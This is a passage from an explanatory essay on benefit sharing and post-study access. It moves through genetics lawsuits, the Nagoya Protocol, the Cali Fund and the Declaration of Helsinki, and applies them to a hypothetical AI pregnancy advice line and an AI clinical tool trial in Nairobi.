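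Data colonialism resembles a structural account of exploitation, but it is more demanding. An extra $3.50 per woman would satisfy Wertheimer but not Hao, because the company would still decide what to build, for whom, and when to stop. She prefers small, specialised systems that communities control, and names Te Hiku's speech tools and the African research network Masakhane as models. This approach is plausible for transcribing speech but harder for medical advice, where local services often build on large models from elsewhere, as Penda did with GPT-4o. If a country refused all foreign systems until it had its own, its patients would have to wait.

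### The case for free access

The main reply to the critics is that free access does a great deal of good, and that charging from the start would exclude the people who need it most. There is strong evidence that charging would exclude them. In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas (2010) randomised the price that pregnant women paid for insecticide-treated bed nets at Kenyan antenatal clinics. When the price rose from nothing to 60 cents, the share of women who took a net fell by 60 percentage points. Demand for advice by text may respond differently to price, but a fee of $2.50 would probably stop many women from using the service.

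A fee would also skew the data. The women who paid would tend to be better off, so the company would test and improve the assistant on their messages, and the assistant would serve poorer women worse if the fee were ever dropped. The critics want the assistant to work for poor women, and it is more likely to do so if poor women can use it from the beginning.

The reply is a reason to keep the service free, but it does not establish what the company may take in return. Advertising, public money and donations can also keep a service free, though each has drawbacks. The company could also pay a fairer price for the messages without reducing the women's access. It could keep the line free for every user and pay the missing $3.50 per user to the clinics in their districts.

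## Benefit sharing in genetics and biodiversity, and what it has paid

Paying the clinics in the women's districts would be a form of benefit sharing, which means giving those who supply a resource for research or a product a fair share of the resulting benefits, in money or otherwise. Patients, geneticists and judges have argued for decades about what people should get for their cells and DNA. Governments have argued for almost as long about the same question for plants, animals and microbes, and have written treaties on it. The two debates have stayed largely separate because the parties to the main biodiversity treaty agreed in 1995 that it does not cover human genes. The treaties give rights to states and communities, whereas the claims in human genetics have mostly come from patients and their families.

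### What patients won in court

John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and in 1976 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed his spleen to treat it. Moore later alleged in a lawsuit that his doctor, David Golde, had him fly in from Seattle over the next seven years to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, and told him his health required it. Meanwhile, Golde was turning Moore's cells into a cell line (a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory), which the university patented. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

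In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court refused to treat Moore's cells as his property once they had left his body. The judges feared that the source of a sample might sue any scientist who received it from a colleague. But they let Moore sue his doctor, David Golde, for hiding a commercial interest in the cells, because a doctor who asks for consent must disclose any personal stake that might affect his judgement.

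Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, partly because this right gives a patient so little. A patient who learns about the money can refuse, but he cannot agree on condition that he gets a share. The duty also binds only the doctor, so the company that sells the product owes the patient nothing.

A federal court in Florida drew the duty even more narrowly in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003). Daniel Greenberg's children had Canavan disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. He and other parents gave a researcher tissue, family records and money to find the gene, expecting a cheap test to follow. The researcher found the gene in 1993, and his hospital patented it and charged laboratories a royalty on each test. The judge held that a researcher, unlike a treating doctor, has no duty to disclose his economic interests to donors. He also rejected the parents' property claim, but he allowed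 a claim for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs at least partly to another. The parents had invested time and money in the work as well as tissue. Under a settlement later that year, the hospital could keep charging for tests, but scientists looking for a cure could use the gene free.

Under this reasoning, a nurse on the hypothetical pregnancy line might have to disclose any shares they own in the AI company. The company itself might have no such duty if it counts as a researcher and not as anyone's doctor.

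Families who bargained before handing over samples did better. Sharon and Patrick Terry, whose two children have a genetic disorder called PXE, set up a charity that collected blood and tissue from patients and gave researchers access only on agreed terms. When the gene was patented in 2004, Sharon Terry was a co-inventor, and she assigned her rights to the charity. The Terrys had no more legal ownership of DNA than the Greenbergs, but they held samples that researchers needed.

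In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without telling her, and she died that year at 31. Her cells were the first human cells to keep multiplying in a laboratory, and companies still sell them under the name HeLa. Her family learned of this only in the 1970s. In 2013 scientists published the cells' genome, which also revealed something about her descendants. The US National Institutes of Health then agreed to put two family members on the committee that reviews requests for the data, but the agreement brought the family no money. In 2021 Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier, for unjust enrichment. The company settled in August 2023 on confidential terms, before any court ruled on the merits, so the case doesn't show what a contribution of cells is worth. The estate has since sued other firms.

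### A percentage of profit

In 2000, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, proposed that companies give a percentage of their annual net profit, for example 1% to 3%, to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work. The committee did not want to limit the benefits to study participants, since people share most of their genes. If research made no profit, it said, participants should at least hear the general results, and a community might still get some of the health care it needed.

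HUGO's committee opposed payments large enough to tempt people into research against their better judgement, but it exempted training, health care and royalties spent on humanitarian purposes. The exemption makes sense because a woman can use a new clinic whether or not she gave a sample, so the clinic puts little pressure on her to give one. Paying a district $3.50 for each user of the pregnancy line would weaken this protection slightly, because a woman's neighbours would gain when she signed up.

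HUGO had no power to enforce the percentage, and it never became standard practice. Guidelines for genetic research in Africa have focused on other kinds of benefit. Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa), a research programme funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, published a framework in 2017 under which African people should benefit from studies of their DNA and African scientists should take a real part in the work. H3Africa trained researchers, built sample banks on the continent and gave its own scientists time to work on their data before outsiders could publish from them. These benefits have probably lasted longer than payments of the same value would have, but they go to universities first and do little for the people who gave blood, at least until the research improves treatment.

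African universities have also had to insist on their terms after sending samples abroad. In 2019 Stellenbosch University in South Africa asked the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics laboratory, to return samples. People connected with the work had alleged that the institute planned to commercialise a gene-testing chip developed from African DNA without proper agreements. The institute denied wrongdoing.

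### Consent, then terms, then benefits

Until the 1990s, a company that collected a useful plant abroad usually owed its country of origin nothing. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments adopted in 1992, recognised each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, in force since 2014, set out in more detail how a company should obtain them. Suppose a detergent maker wants a bacterium from a hot spring abroad, because its enzymes might survive a hot wash. The company should go through three steps:

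1. Prior informed consent. It tells the country's authorities what it wants and why, and asks permission. If it uses a community's traditional knowledge, or if the community has rights over the resource, the community must also agree.
2. Mutually agreed terms. The parties sign a contract that settles fees, royalties, publication and whether the company may pass the bacterium to anyone else.
3. Shared benefits. The company pays what it promised, or provides it in another form, such as training for local scientists.

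The order matters because a country's bargaining power is greatest before the bacterium leaves. The protocol also obliges the company's home government to check that firms there obtained their samples properly. The United States never ratified the convention, so American authorities have no such duty.

South African researchers took these steps in reverse order with hoodia, a succulent plant that San hunters chewed to suppress hunger and thirst. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state body, studied the plant for years, patented its appetite-suppressing ingredients in the mid-1990s and licensed them to Phytopharm, a British firm, which brought in Pfizer. No one had asked the San for permission. A Phytopharm executive reportedly believed that they had died out, although about 100,000 San live in southern Africa. After a newspaper exposed the project in 2001, the San negotiated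 with the council. Their 2003 agreement gave them 8% of the milestone payments the council received as the drug passed stages of development, and 6% of the council's royalties.

The San were to get a percentage of the council's income, not of sales. If the council had earned a 5% royalty, the San would have received 30 cents for every $100 of product sold. There were no sales, because Pfizer pulled out in 2003 and Unilever, which took over the project, dropped it in 2008 over doubts about safety and effectiveness. The San trust had received roughly 560,000 rand, less than $100,000.

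Rooibos, a South African herbal tea, has paid better. San and Khoi leaders argued that the trade rested on their ancestors' knowledge, and a government-commissioned study found no evidence against them. After nine years of talks, the industry agreed in 2019 to pay 1.5% of the price at which processors buy the leaf from farmers. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12.2 million rand (some $700,000). The tea already had a large market, while most experimental drugs never reach one. The levy also applies to all the leaf processors buy, so nobody has to prove how much each blend owes to particular ancestors' knowledge.

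### What the Nagoya Protocol has paid

In 2026, governments reported for the first time how much money their countries had received under their national versions of these rules. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, took the figures from all 103 national reports filed in the first half of the year. Countries had received about $54 million in total, including about $4 million for traditional knowledge. Of the 65 countries with laws on the subject, only 22 reported receiving any money, and five of those 22 received 92% of the total.

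| Country | Total reported | Period covered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | 8 years 2 months | $4.2 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | 7 years 2 months | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | 7 years 8 months | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | 25 years | $80,000 |

All the countries together received an average of about $6.2 million a year. Large companies typically spend between several hundred thousand dollars and several million a year on complying with more than 100 national laws, according to the lawyers Van Vooren and Gevrenova, and a few spend over $10 million. If so, one company can spend more on compliance than all governments together receive. The lawyers give no data for these costs beyond their experience with clients, and they have an interest in the matter because Van Vooren represents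 the industry on the steering committee of a rival scheme. The $54 million figure is better supported, because they report that the convention's secretariat reached similar figures from the same documents.

The total is too low in some ways and too high in others. It leaves out training, shared research and other benefits without a price, and contracts between companies and villages may never appear in a government's report. But it also covers a period in Brazil that began long before the protocol existed, and not all the money reached conservation or communities. Running Brazil's fund took at least $315,000, about 16% of what the country reported.

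India's lead probably comes from charging companies by their sales. Guidelines issued in 2014 set the charge at 0.1% to 0.5% of sales for firms that trade in products made from Indian species. Like the rooibos levy, the charge is closer to a tax on existing trade than to a royalty on a discovery. In 2018 a court in Uttarakhand confirmed that Indian firms had to pay, not only foreign ones. The state's biodiversity board had sought about 20 million rupees from Divya Pharmacy, which makes herbal medicines.

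### When the resource is a copied file

A company no longer needs the bacterium itself to use its genes. Scientists record the order of the chemical units in its DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and deposit the string in a public database that anyone can search. Negotiators call such records digital sequence information. A detergent maker can download 10,000 versions of an enzyme's gene, compare them, and order a synthetic gene that matches none of them exactly.

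Suppose the 10,000 versions came from 60 countries. Many records don't state where the organism came from, and even complete records would not show how much each version contributed to the final design. The company also never has to ask permission, because it doesn't need to approach anyone for a sample. A developer that downloads a public archive of messages from a pregnancy line would be in much the same position.

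The convention's members first took up the problem in 2016, and in 2022 they agreed to deal with it through a shared mechanism instead of separate contracts. At their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, they set up the Cali Fund on terms that Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), a reporting service on UN talks, describes as partly non-binding.

The Cali Fund's founders gave up on tracing which sequences each company used, so companies in sectors that plausibly rely on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding and biotechnology, should pay regardless. According to the fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report*, a company should contribute if its three-year averages exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. At least half the money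 would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

A biotechnology firm with $300 million in the bank but no sales or profit passes only one threshold, so it owes nothing. A drug company with $1 billion in revenue and $250 million in profit would pay $2.5 million at the profit rate or $1 million at the revenue rate, and would presumably choose the revenue rate. The two rates give the same sum when profit is 10% of revenue, so companies with higher margins pay less at the revenue rate.

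### Seven thousand dollars

By October 2026, some 20 months after its launch, the UN biodiversity fund had received $7,085. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, lists $5,000 from the British firm Prozomix, $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM and $1,000 from the British firm TierraViva AI. Two others had pledged $3,571. The fund's designers had mentioned a possible $1 billion a year, which would require companies with combined profits of $100 billion to pay the full 1%.

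Van Vooren and Gevrenova cite a draft study for the convention that put the fund's likely income anywhere between $5 million and $1 billion a year, with the upper end out of reach unless the rules became much clearer. Payment is voluntary, and Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Pakhi Das of Plant-for-the-Planet, a charity, said that no country had passed or was discussing a law to encourage contributions. In 2025 the fund also lacked the money to hire its own secretariat, and borrowed staff from the convention's secretariat.

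An older scheme for crop seeds also started slowly, even though some payments were compulsory. Under a 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources, a breeder that takes seed from a shared pool owes a percentage of its sales if it markets a new variety bred from that seed and stops others from using the variety for research and breeding. The treaty came into force in 2004, but the first compulsory payment, about $119,000 from a Dutch vegetable seed company, arrived in 2018. This was partly because breeding a variety takes years, but companies could also avoid the charge by getting their seed elsewhere.

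Delegates discussed the Cali Fund at the convention's conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The COP17 Presidency's letter to ministers, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources*, lists their remaining disagreements, including whether a company should pay on its total revenue or only on products that use sequence data, and whether the fund should start paying out before 2028. The conference president then submitted a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. It kept the same indicative rates, asked for a study of payment by product, and proposed a working group to refine the rules if funding was available. Under the draft, the fund could give out money before the next conference only if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received.

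Countries approved all the major negotiating texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), so they very likely adopted the draft or something near it. The contributions therefore remain voluntary at least until the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028, where members are due to review how well the mechanism works.

### Viruses for vaccines

Indonesia got more in return for its viruses by withholding them. Countries had long sent flu samples to WHO-coordinated laboratories, which passed promising strains to vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia expected the vaccine to go to rich countries first and cost more than its people could pay.

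WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework for pandemic flu. Manufacturers that use the laboratory network pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs, and sign contracts to supply WHO with vaccines or other products in a pandemic. Their annual payments are more than four times what all countries together receive in a year under the Nagoya Protocol. Unlike the firms that download gene sequences, these manufacturers are few, need fresh virus samples regularly, and deal with one body under one set of terms.

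WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other pathogens in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic, manufacturers that joined the system would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they were making against the pathogen, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. Negotiators were supposed to settle the details by May 2026 in an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Their disagreements include whether users of pathogen sequences must register and sign a contract before downloading them. Van Vooren, who advises drug companies on the talks, still listed the technical details as under negotiation in the second half of 2026. The agreement has not yet delivered any doses because countries cannot sign it until they have adopted the annex.

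### Compensation, fairness and solidarity

People defend benefit sharing for different reasons, which lead to different recipients. One reason is that those who contributed to a product should be compensated. This fits the San, whose knowledge led researchers to the plant they studied. It is hard to apply to sequence data, because nobody can say which of 60 countries contributed what. Even with a physical plant, the contributor may be unclear. Hoodia also grows in Namibia and Botswana, where other San communities knew its uses just as well.

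Fairness is a different reason to share benefits. A village that leaves its forest standing gives up the income from timber or farmland, and the whole world can then use the species that survive there. If others profit from those species and the village gets nothing, the village has paid for their gain. This argument holds without tracing a particular gene, because the villagers gave up the income whichever species proved useful. It also explains why the Cali Fund's money is meant for conservation and for the communities that carry it out. But it applies poorly to a patient like Moore, who would have had his spleen removed anyway and whose complaint was that Golde had deceived him.

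HUGO's committee relied partly on solidarity, the view that the human genome is a shared inheritance and that people in need should benefit from research on it whether or not they took part. This avoids arbitrarily rewarding only the few people whose samples proved valuable. A sceptic can reply that the duty to help people in need falls on everyone who can, so governments should meet it through ordinary taxes rather than single out drug makers. The best answer is that drug makers use more of what people provided in common than others do. That answer relies partly on the fairness argument, and it justifies a charge that rises with a firm's use of the resource. Profit is only a rough measure of that use.

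### The objections

The drug industry's main complaint is that the Cali Fund charges firms for something they may not have used. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the industry's international federation, IFPMA, called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Guilherme Cintra, its director of innovation policy, told AFP that the scheme overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how drug makers use the data. The complaint has some merit in marginal cases. A cosmetics firm that sells only mineral sunscreen is in a listed sector but might never have used a sequence database. Charging by product would spare that firm, but companies would have to record which data went into each product. The founders wanted to avoid that tracing, and it would reward firms for keeping poor records.

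Companies also fear paying twice. Of the 22 countries that reported money under the Nagoya Protocol, 14, including India and Brazil, have laws that cover sequence data as well as physical samples. A firm could pay the Cali Fund and then get a bill from India for the same sequence. The fund is supposed to issue certificates to prevent this, but they help only if national authorities accept them. Governments could remove this objection by changing their laws, though those whose laws raise the most money would have to give up some income.

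Indigenous organisations support the fund's purpose but object that money does not replace consent. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (2026) told negotiators in August that a researcher who obtained a sample under a Nagoya contract has no right to put the sample's sequence in a public database without the community's explicit agreement. It wanted members to make sequences public only "as appropriate", with an exception for sacred or secret knowledge. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, similarly asked in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that provider countries and communities have a real voice in how scientists create and use the data.

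Many scientists would resist this, because free databases let a laboratory in Nairobi or Lima work with the same sequences as one in Boston. Restricting uploads would leave millions of existing sequences open and could hold back research in poor countries. Still, upload is the last point at which a community can refuse, and the forum's request covers only material researchers obtained from Indigenous peoples and local communities.

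The forum also worries about who will hold the money. The convention gives states, not peoples, sovereignty over genetic resources, and some governments have poor relations with the Indigenous peoples within their borders. The forum therefore asked that the fund's first review examine whether communities can receive payments directly. The Yerevan draft allows direct payment to institutions that Indigenous peoples name, but only in line with national legislation, so a government could pass a law requiring the money to go through a ministry.

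## What is owed to users when the deployment ends

When the hypothetical pregnancy line's two years of funding run out, the company keeps its test set and its model, but women who become pregnant in the third year have no line to text. Medical researchers have argued since the 1990s about post-study access, that is, whether people who help test a treatment should keep getting it after the study ends.

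### The HIV trials that started the argument

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France found that the drug AZT, given to pregnant women with HIV and then to their newborns, cut the share of infected babies from about 25% to 8%. The full course cost about $800, far more than most poor countries could pay. Researchers, many funded by the US government, therefore tested shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and gave some of the women a placebo.

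Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American campaign group, attacked the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997, mainly because the placebo groups went without a treatment that doctors already knew to work. They also objected that the host countries were unlikely to get the drugs afterwards because of the price. *Fair Benefits and Its Critics* (Wendler and Shah, 2017) treats this problem as the typical case of exploitation in research. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the US government's main health research and disease control agencies, replied that countries unable to afford the full course needed to know whether a cheap one was better than nothing. According to *A new look at international research ethics*, some defenders of the trials associated the criticism with imperialistic attitudes.

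In 1998, a Thai trial found that a short course of zidovudine halved mother-to-child transmission of HIV, and Thailand built a national programme within a few years. But in 2004 only about 10% of pregnant women with HIV in low- and middle-income countries were receiving preventive drugs. The trials could produce a treatment that poor countries could use, as Varmus and Satcher had argued, but the critics were right that this did not make it available in clinics.

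### From a guarantee to a plan

The World Medical Association first adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its ethical principles for research on people, in 1964. *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) dates the association's emphasis on post-study access to 1989, but most accounts start with the 2000 revision, in which the association promised the most. It has changed that promise four times since.

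| Version | What participants should get | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Every patient is assured of the best methods the study identified | Not stated |
| 2004 note | Access to beneficial methods, or to other appropriate care, worked out while planning the study | Whoever plans the study, with review by an ethics committee |
| 2008 | Access, or "other appropriate care or benefits", described in the study protocol | Whoever writes the protocol |
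| 2013 | Access for all who still need an intervention found beneficial | Sponsors, researchers and host governments "should" provide for it |
| 2024 | The same, if the intervention is also reasonably safe | Sponsors and researchers "must" arrange it |

According to *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*, two arguments weakened the 2000 guarantee of post-trial access. Drug companies pointed out that regulators take time to approve a drug, so nobody can guarantee it on the day a trial ends. The World Medical Association came to think that access was a duty of the state, not of an individual researcher. It therefore added a note of clarification to the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2004). Bioethics Today's *WMA "Clarifies" Helsinki Declaration* said this might be the most significant shift in the document's history. The association's 2008 text kept the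 option of substituting other care. Latin American countries rejected the weaker wording, and Brazil made post-trial access a legal duty.

Palacios (2013) observes in *Post-trial access and the new version of the Declaration of Helsinki* that the 2013 revision was the first to ask governments to take responsibility. He also notes that in a blinded trial, months can pass after the last visit before the investigator learns which patients had the new drug, and patients on continuous treatment need treatment in the meantime. But the revision named three responsible parties without dividing the work among them, and *When the Trial Ends*, an article on trials of psychedelic drugs, argues that people are less likely to carry out a duty this vague.

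Before a clinical trial starts, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) requires its sponsors and researchers to arrange post-trial provisions for all participants who still need an intervention that the trial finds beneficial and reasonably safe. They may provide the intervention themselves or arrange for a health system or government to do so. The protocol must describe the provisions, researchers must tell participants the specifics when asking for consent, and an ethics committee must approve any exception. The association's working group explains in *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) that it strengthened the wording after a meeting at the Vatican on research in poor settings.

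This duty covers only people who took part in a clinical trial, not their neighbours. The Declaration takes effect through ethics committees, journals and national rules such as Brazil's, and is not itself a law. A pregnancy line that a ministry simply launches is not a clinical trial, but it probably becomes one if the company assigns women at random to two versions of the assistant and compares their health.

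### What research with vulnerable groups must offer

Another part of the Declaration applies more broadly, to all medical research, including research on identifiable data. It allows research with people in situations of particular vulnerability only if the research responds to their health needs and priorities and they stand to benefit from the resulting knowledge, practices or interventions. Researchers should also include them only if the research cannot be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen their disadvantage. The 2013 text had "needs or priorities", so a study of a real health problem that the community did not consider a priority would have met that condition then but should fail it now.

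The same revision warns that such people risk "being wronged" as well as harmed. PREPARED, a European research ethics project, had asked the association to keep that phrase, giving deceit as an example of a wrong. The project also asked for the word "fairly" in the passage on including vulnerable people, so that one poor district would not have to put up with repeated visits from researchers.

Testing the pregnancy assistant on the women's own messages easily meets the first condition, but using those messages to test a tool for American insurers does not. The second condition is weaker than it looks, because knowledge counts as a benefit. The company could publish how many emergencies its assistant missed, close the line, and argue that the women's health system had gained from the finding. Alex John London, a philosopher who has written on international trials, notes that people have interpreted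 the responsiveness requirement in conflicting ways. Whether the women are owed the assistant itself depends on a longer-running dispute about what a host community should get.

### Reasonable availability and fair benefits

Under the first position, known as reasonable availability, the tested product has to reach the population that hosted the test. CIOMS adopted this position in its 1993 research ethics guidelines. The 2016 version asks sponsors and researchers to "make every effort", together with the government, to make any resulting product or knowledge available to that population as soon as possible. Unlike the Declaration's rule on trials, this covers people who never took part. The position is appealing because it gives companies little reason to test drugs in poor countries if they mean to sell them only in rich ones.

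The standard of making the resulting product available fails when there is no product. Wendler and Shah point out that early-phase trials, observational studies and trials of drugs that turn out not to work all burden participants and leave nothing to make available, and that these may be the majority of studies. *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries* (2004), written by participants in a 2001 conference in Malawi, called the standard "sometimes too stringent, and sometimes too lenient". It can be too lenient when a product does exist, if a company need only register the drug for sale. *Benefit Sharing*, a chapter on genetic research, argues that the minimum should go beyond a licence.

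The Malawi conference proposed fair benefits instead. Its members followed Alan Wertheimer's view that exploitation depends on how much people get and not on what kind of thing they get. Research must still respond to local health needs, but the reward can be clinics, training, jobs or treatment for some other disease, on three conditions:

1. The benefits are fair given the risks and burdens people take on and how much others gain from their contribution.
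2. The host community helps to decide what the benefits are.
3. The terms are public, ideally in an international register of past deals, so that others can compare.

A strict standard of reasonable availability would have ruled out the trial of Havrix, a hepatitis A vaccine, while a fair benefits standard could allow it. In the early 1990s, US Army researchers, the Thai health ministry and the manufacturer tested Havrix on about 40,000 Thai children. The vaccine worked, but it was too expensive for Thailand's public programme, and its main market was travellers from rich countries. However, the children in both trial groups also received a vaccine against hepatitis B, a worse disease, and Thailand gained research capacity.

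Critics of fair benefits think it leaves too much to bargaining. Alex John London and Kevin Zollman (2010) predicted a race to the bottom. A sponsor can often run the same trial in any of a dozen countries, so it can turn down one that asks for a clinic and choose one that will accept a refrigerator. A public register of past deals might make this worse by showing sponsors the least anyone has accepted. Angela Ballantyne objected that the framework requires fairness but gives no principle for deciding what is fair. Guidelines offer little help. *When they see us, it’s like they have seen the benefits!*, a study of negotiations on the Kenyan coast, cites a review of 16 sets of guidelines that found discrepancies in how they treat benefits.

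In *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research*, London (2005) objects to how the debate is framed. He thinks it has avoided broad questions of social justice in favour of tractable ones about single studies, and that it should tie research to the social conditions that make people ill. Wendler and Shah accept that the injustice is real, but reply that fair benefits was never presented as covering every duty a sponsor has, and that trying to correct social injustice through individual trials would be odd and inefficient.

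The bioethicist Reidar Lie, whose talk in Malawi started the fair benefits approach, later gave up much of it. In *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* (2010), he still holds that not every trial should have to guarantee supply of the product. But he no longer thinks that benefits should follow each party's contribution, because the point of research is to produce useful knowledge with scarce money, and judging it is unlike working out a fair price for a plumber. His argument seems right for a charity that runs an advice line and publishes what it learns, but the plumber is a much better comparison for a company that takes women's messages to build something it will sell.

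### How often tested products reach the people who tested them

The record on access after research ends is poor. Nancy Kass and Adnan Hyder surveyed researchers for *When Research Is Concluded*, a chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's 2001 report. A third of the American researchers and 48% of those abroad thought the interventions they were testing were unlikely to reach most people in the host country in the foreseeable future.

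Two decades later, *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* tracked access to new drugs after US approval. Within five years, 15% of the drugs were approved in every country where they had been tested, and access was lowest in Africa. These figures probably overstate access, since patients may be unable to afford or find an approved drug.

Planning does make a difference to access after a trial. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months at a time, protected every woman who received it in a trial in South Africa and Uganda. In October 2024, months before any regulator had approved it for that use, its maker, Gilead, licensed six firms to sell cheap copies in 120 countries, including South Africa and Uganda. But the licence left out Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Argentina, whose people had taken part in a second trial.

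Public Citizen's *Letter Regarding Challenges Conducting Research in Developing Countries* criticised the American commission for recommending a lower standard of post-trial availability than the Declaration of Helsinki, even though some sponsors and host countries had already put prior agreements into practice. Some companies also have their own rules. *Continued Access to Investigational Medicinal Products for Clinical Trial Participants* (Kelman, Kang and Crawford, 2019) describes the policy that the drug company Roche published in 2013. In outline, Roche keeps supplying the drug to participants who have a severe condition, still need it and have no suitable alternative, unless they can reasonably get it on the market or it has proved unsafe or ineffective. These conditions are narrow, but patients can read them before joining a trial and know roughly what to expect.

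### What access means when the product keeps changing

A promise of continued access to an AI service could mean at least five things, because the service can change its underlying model several times in two years, whereas a drug remains the same molecule throughout a trial.

The most literal form of continued access is access to the same version of the model. Developers retire old models, but a company could give the ministry a copy to run itself, which would also protect the ministry if the company went bankrupt. However, the copy would keep its mistakes and would not reflect new treatment guidelines, so this is a good fallback but a poor main plan.

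An equally good successor is closer to what a user needs, but someone has to show that it is equally good. The company could test this by running both models on the 5,000 graded messages, and switch only if the new one missed no more emergencies than the old one. The women's messages would then help protect the women who use the service later. The company would have to compare the models in each dialect, though, because a better average can hide the kind of fault that Te Hiku's specialists caught.

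The duty to keep supporting the language matters most after the service has closed. A company that sells the improved model abroad has little commercial reason to keep checking how it performs in a language whose speakers buy nothing. The company could promise to include the language in its release tests for a fixed number of years, which would cost little once the test set exists.

Charging for a service can end users' access just as shutting it down can. India's free ChatGPT plans, which renew at 399 rupees a month, are a small-scale example. Poor women in a district without a clinic probably cannot pay anything, though it does not follow that the company must cover the cost.

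The last possibility is to give each user a copy of her own history, including her due date, blood-pressure readings and the warnings she received. A nurse who takes over her care could use it the same day. European law gives people a right to a copy they can take to another provider when the service relies on their consent or a contract. Because families often share phones, the line should first ask each woman whether to send the copy to her or to a clinic.

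In the Declaration's terms, a participant still needs good advice during her pregnancy, not a particular piece of software. A successor that passes the test would meet that need, as would nurses on the telephone if the ministry hired enough of them.

### Fifteen thousand dollars a year

The trial at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi gives a rough idea of what continuing costs. Agweyu and colleagues counted the text that each consultation sent to and received from GPT-4o, multiplied it by OpenAI's price, and arrived at a mean of $0.04 per patient. At 1,000 visits a day:

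1,000 visits × 365 days × $0.04 = $14,600 a year

This is so little that the tool might pay for itself. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, patients whose clinicians had the tool spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which would come to nearly $55,000 a year. But the interval around that estimate runs from 4 to 25 cents, and a 4-cent saving would just cover the model fees. The team also added this analysis after seeing the trial's main results. And the clinic pays for the model, while the saving goes to whoever pays for the medicines.

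The $14,600 covers little besides the model fees. Penda needs a records system that can send notes to the model, staff who revise the model's instructions, and clinicians who audit its advice, and it has to test each new version. Another clinic might also have to pay for the computing credits and advice that Penda got free from OpenAI. Penda offers outsiders a demonstration copy of the system for $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host, so a year of hosting could add up to $6,000, about 40% of the model fees.

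A sponsor that stops paying for a drug costing thousands of dollars a year can argue that it can't afford to continue, but a developer can hardly say the same of model fees of four cents a visit. The larger expense is the people and systems around the model, which are usually managed by a health ministry rather than the developer.

### Is a tool owed if it showed no clear benefit?

The tool in Nairobi had no significant effect on treatment failure, the outcome the trial was designed to measure. Under the Declaration, participants have a claim only to an intervention that the trial identified as beneficial, so on a strict reading nobody is owed this one. There is good reason to be strict, because the team measured many other outcomes and a tool that does nothing can look good on a few of them by chance.

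However, physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool (odds ratio 1.71), though they judged about 4% of the 1,000 red warnings they reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The trial was too small to rule out a modest drop in treatment failures. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided against extending this one.

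It is sensible to keep running a cheap tool with a plausible small benefit, under audit, if the clinics want it, but this is not owed to the trial's participants. Most of them came in with an infection or some other acute complaint, and within two weeks hardly any still needed the tool. If anyone has a claim, it is the clinics' future patients, who are covered by the reasonable availability standard but not by the Declaration's rule on trials.

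Withdrawal can also create an obligation unrelated to benefit. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, and Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in Poland. After clinics there introduced AI assistance for bowel examinations, doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28% before. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop. But if a tool has this effect, a clinic that loses it ends up worse off than if it had never had it. The same would be true of a ministry that closed its nurse hotline because the assistant had taken over, then lost the assistant. In such cases, whoever introduced the tool should give enough notice and help to restore the lost skills or services.

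### The pregnancy line in its third year

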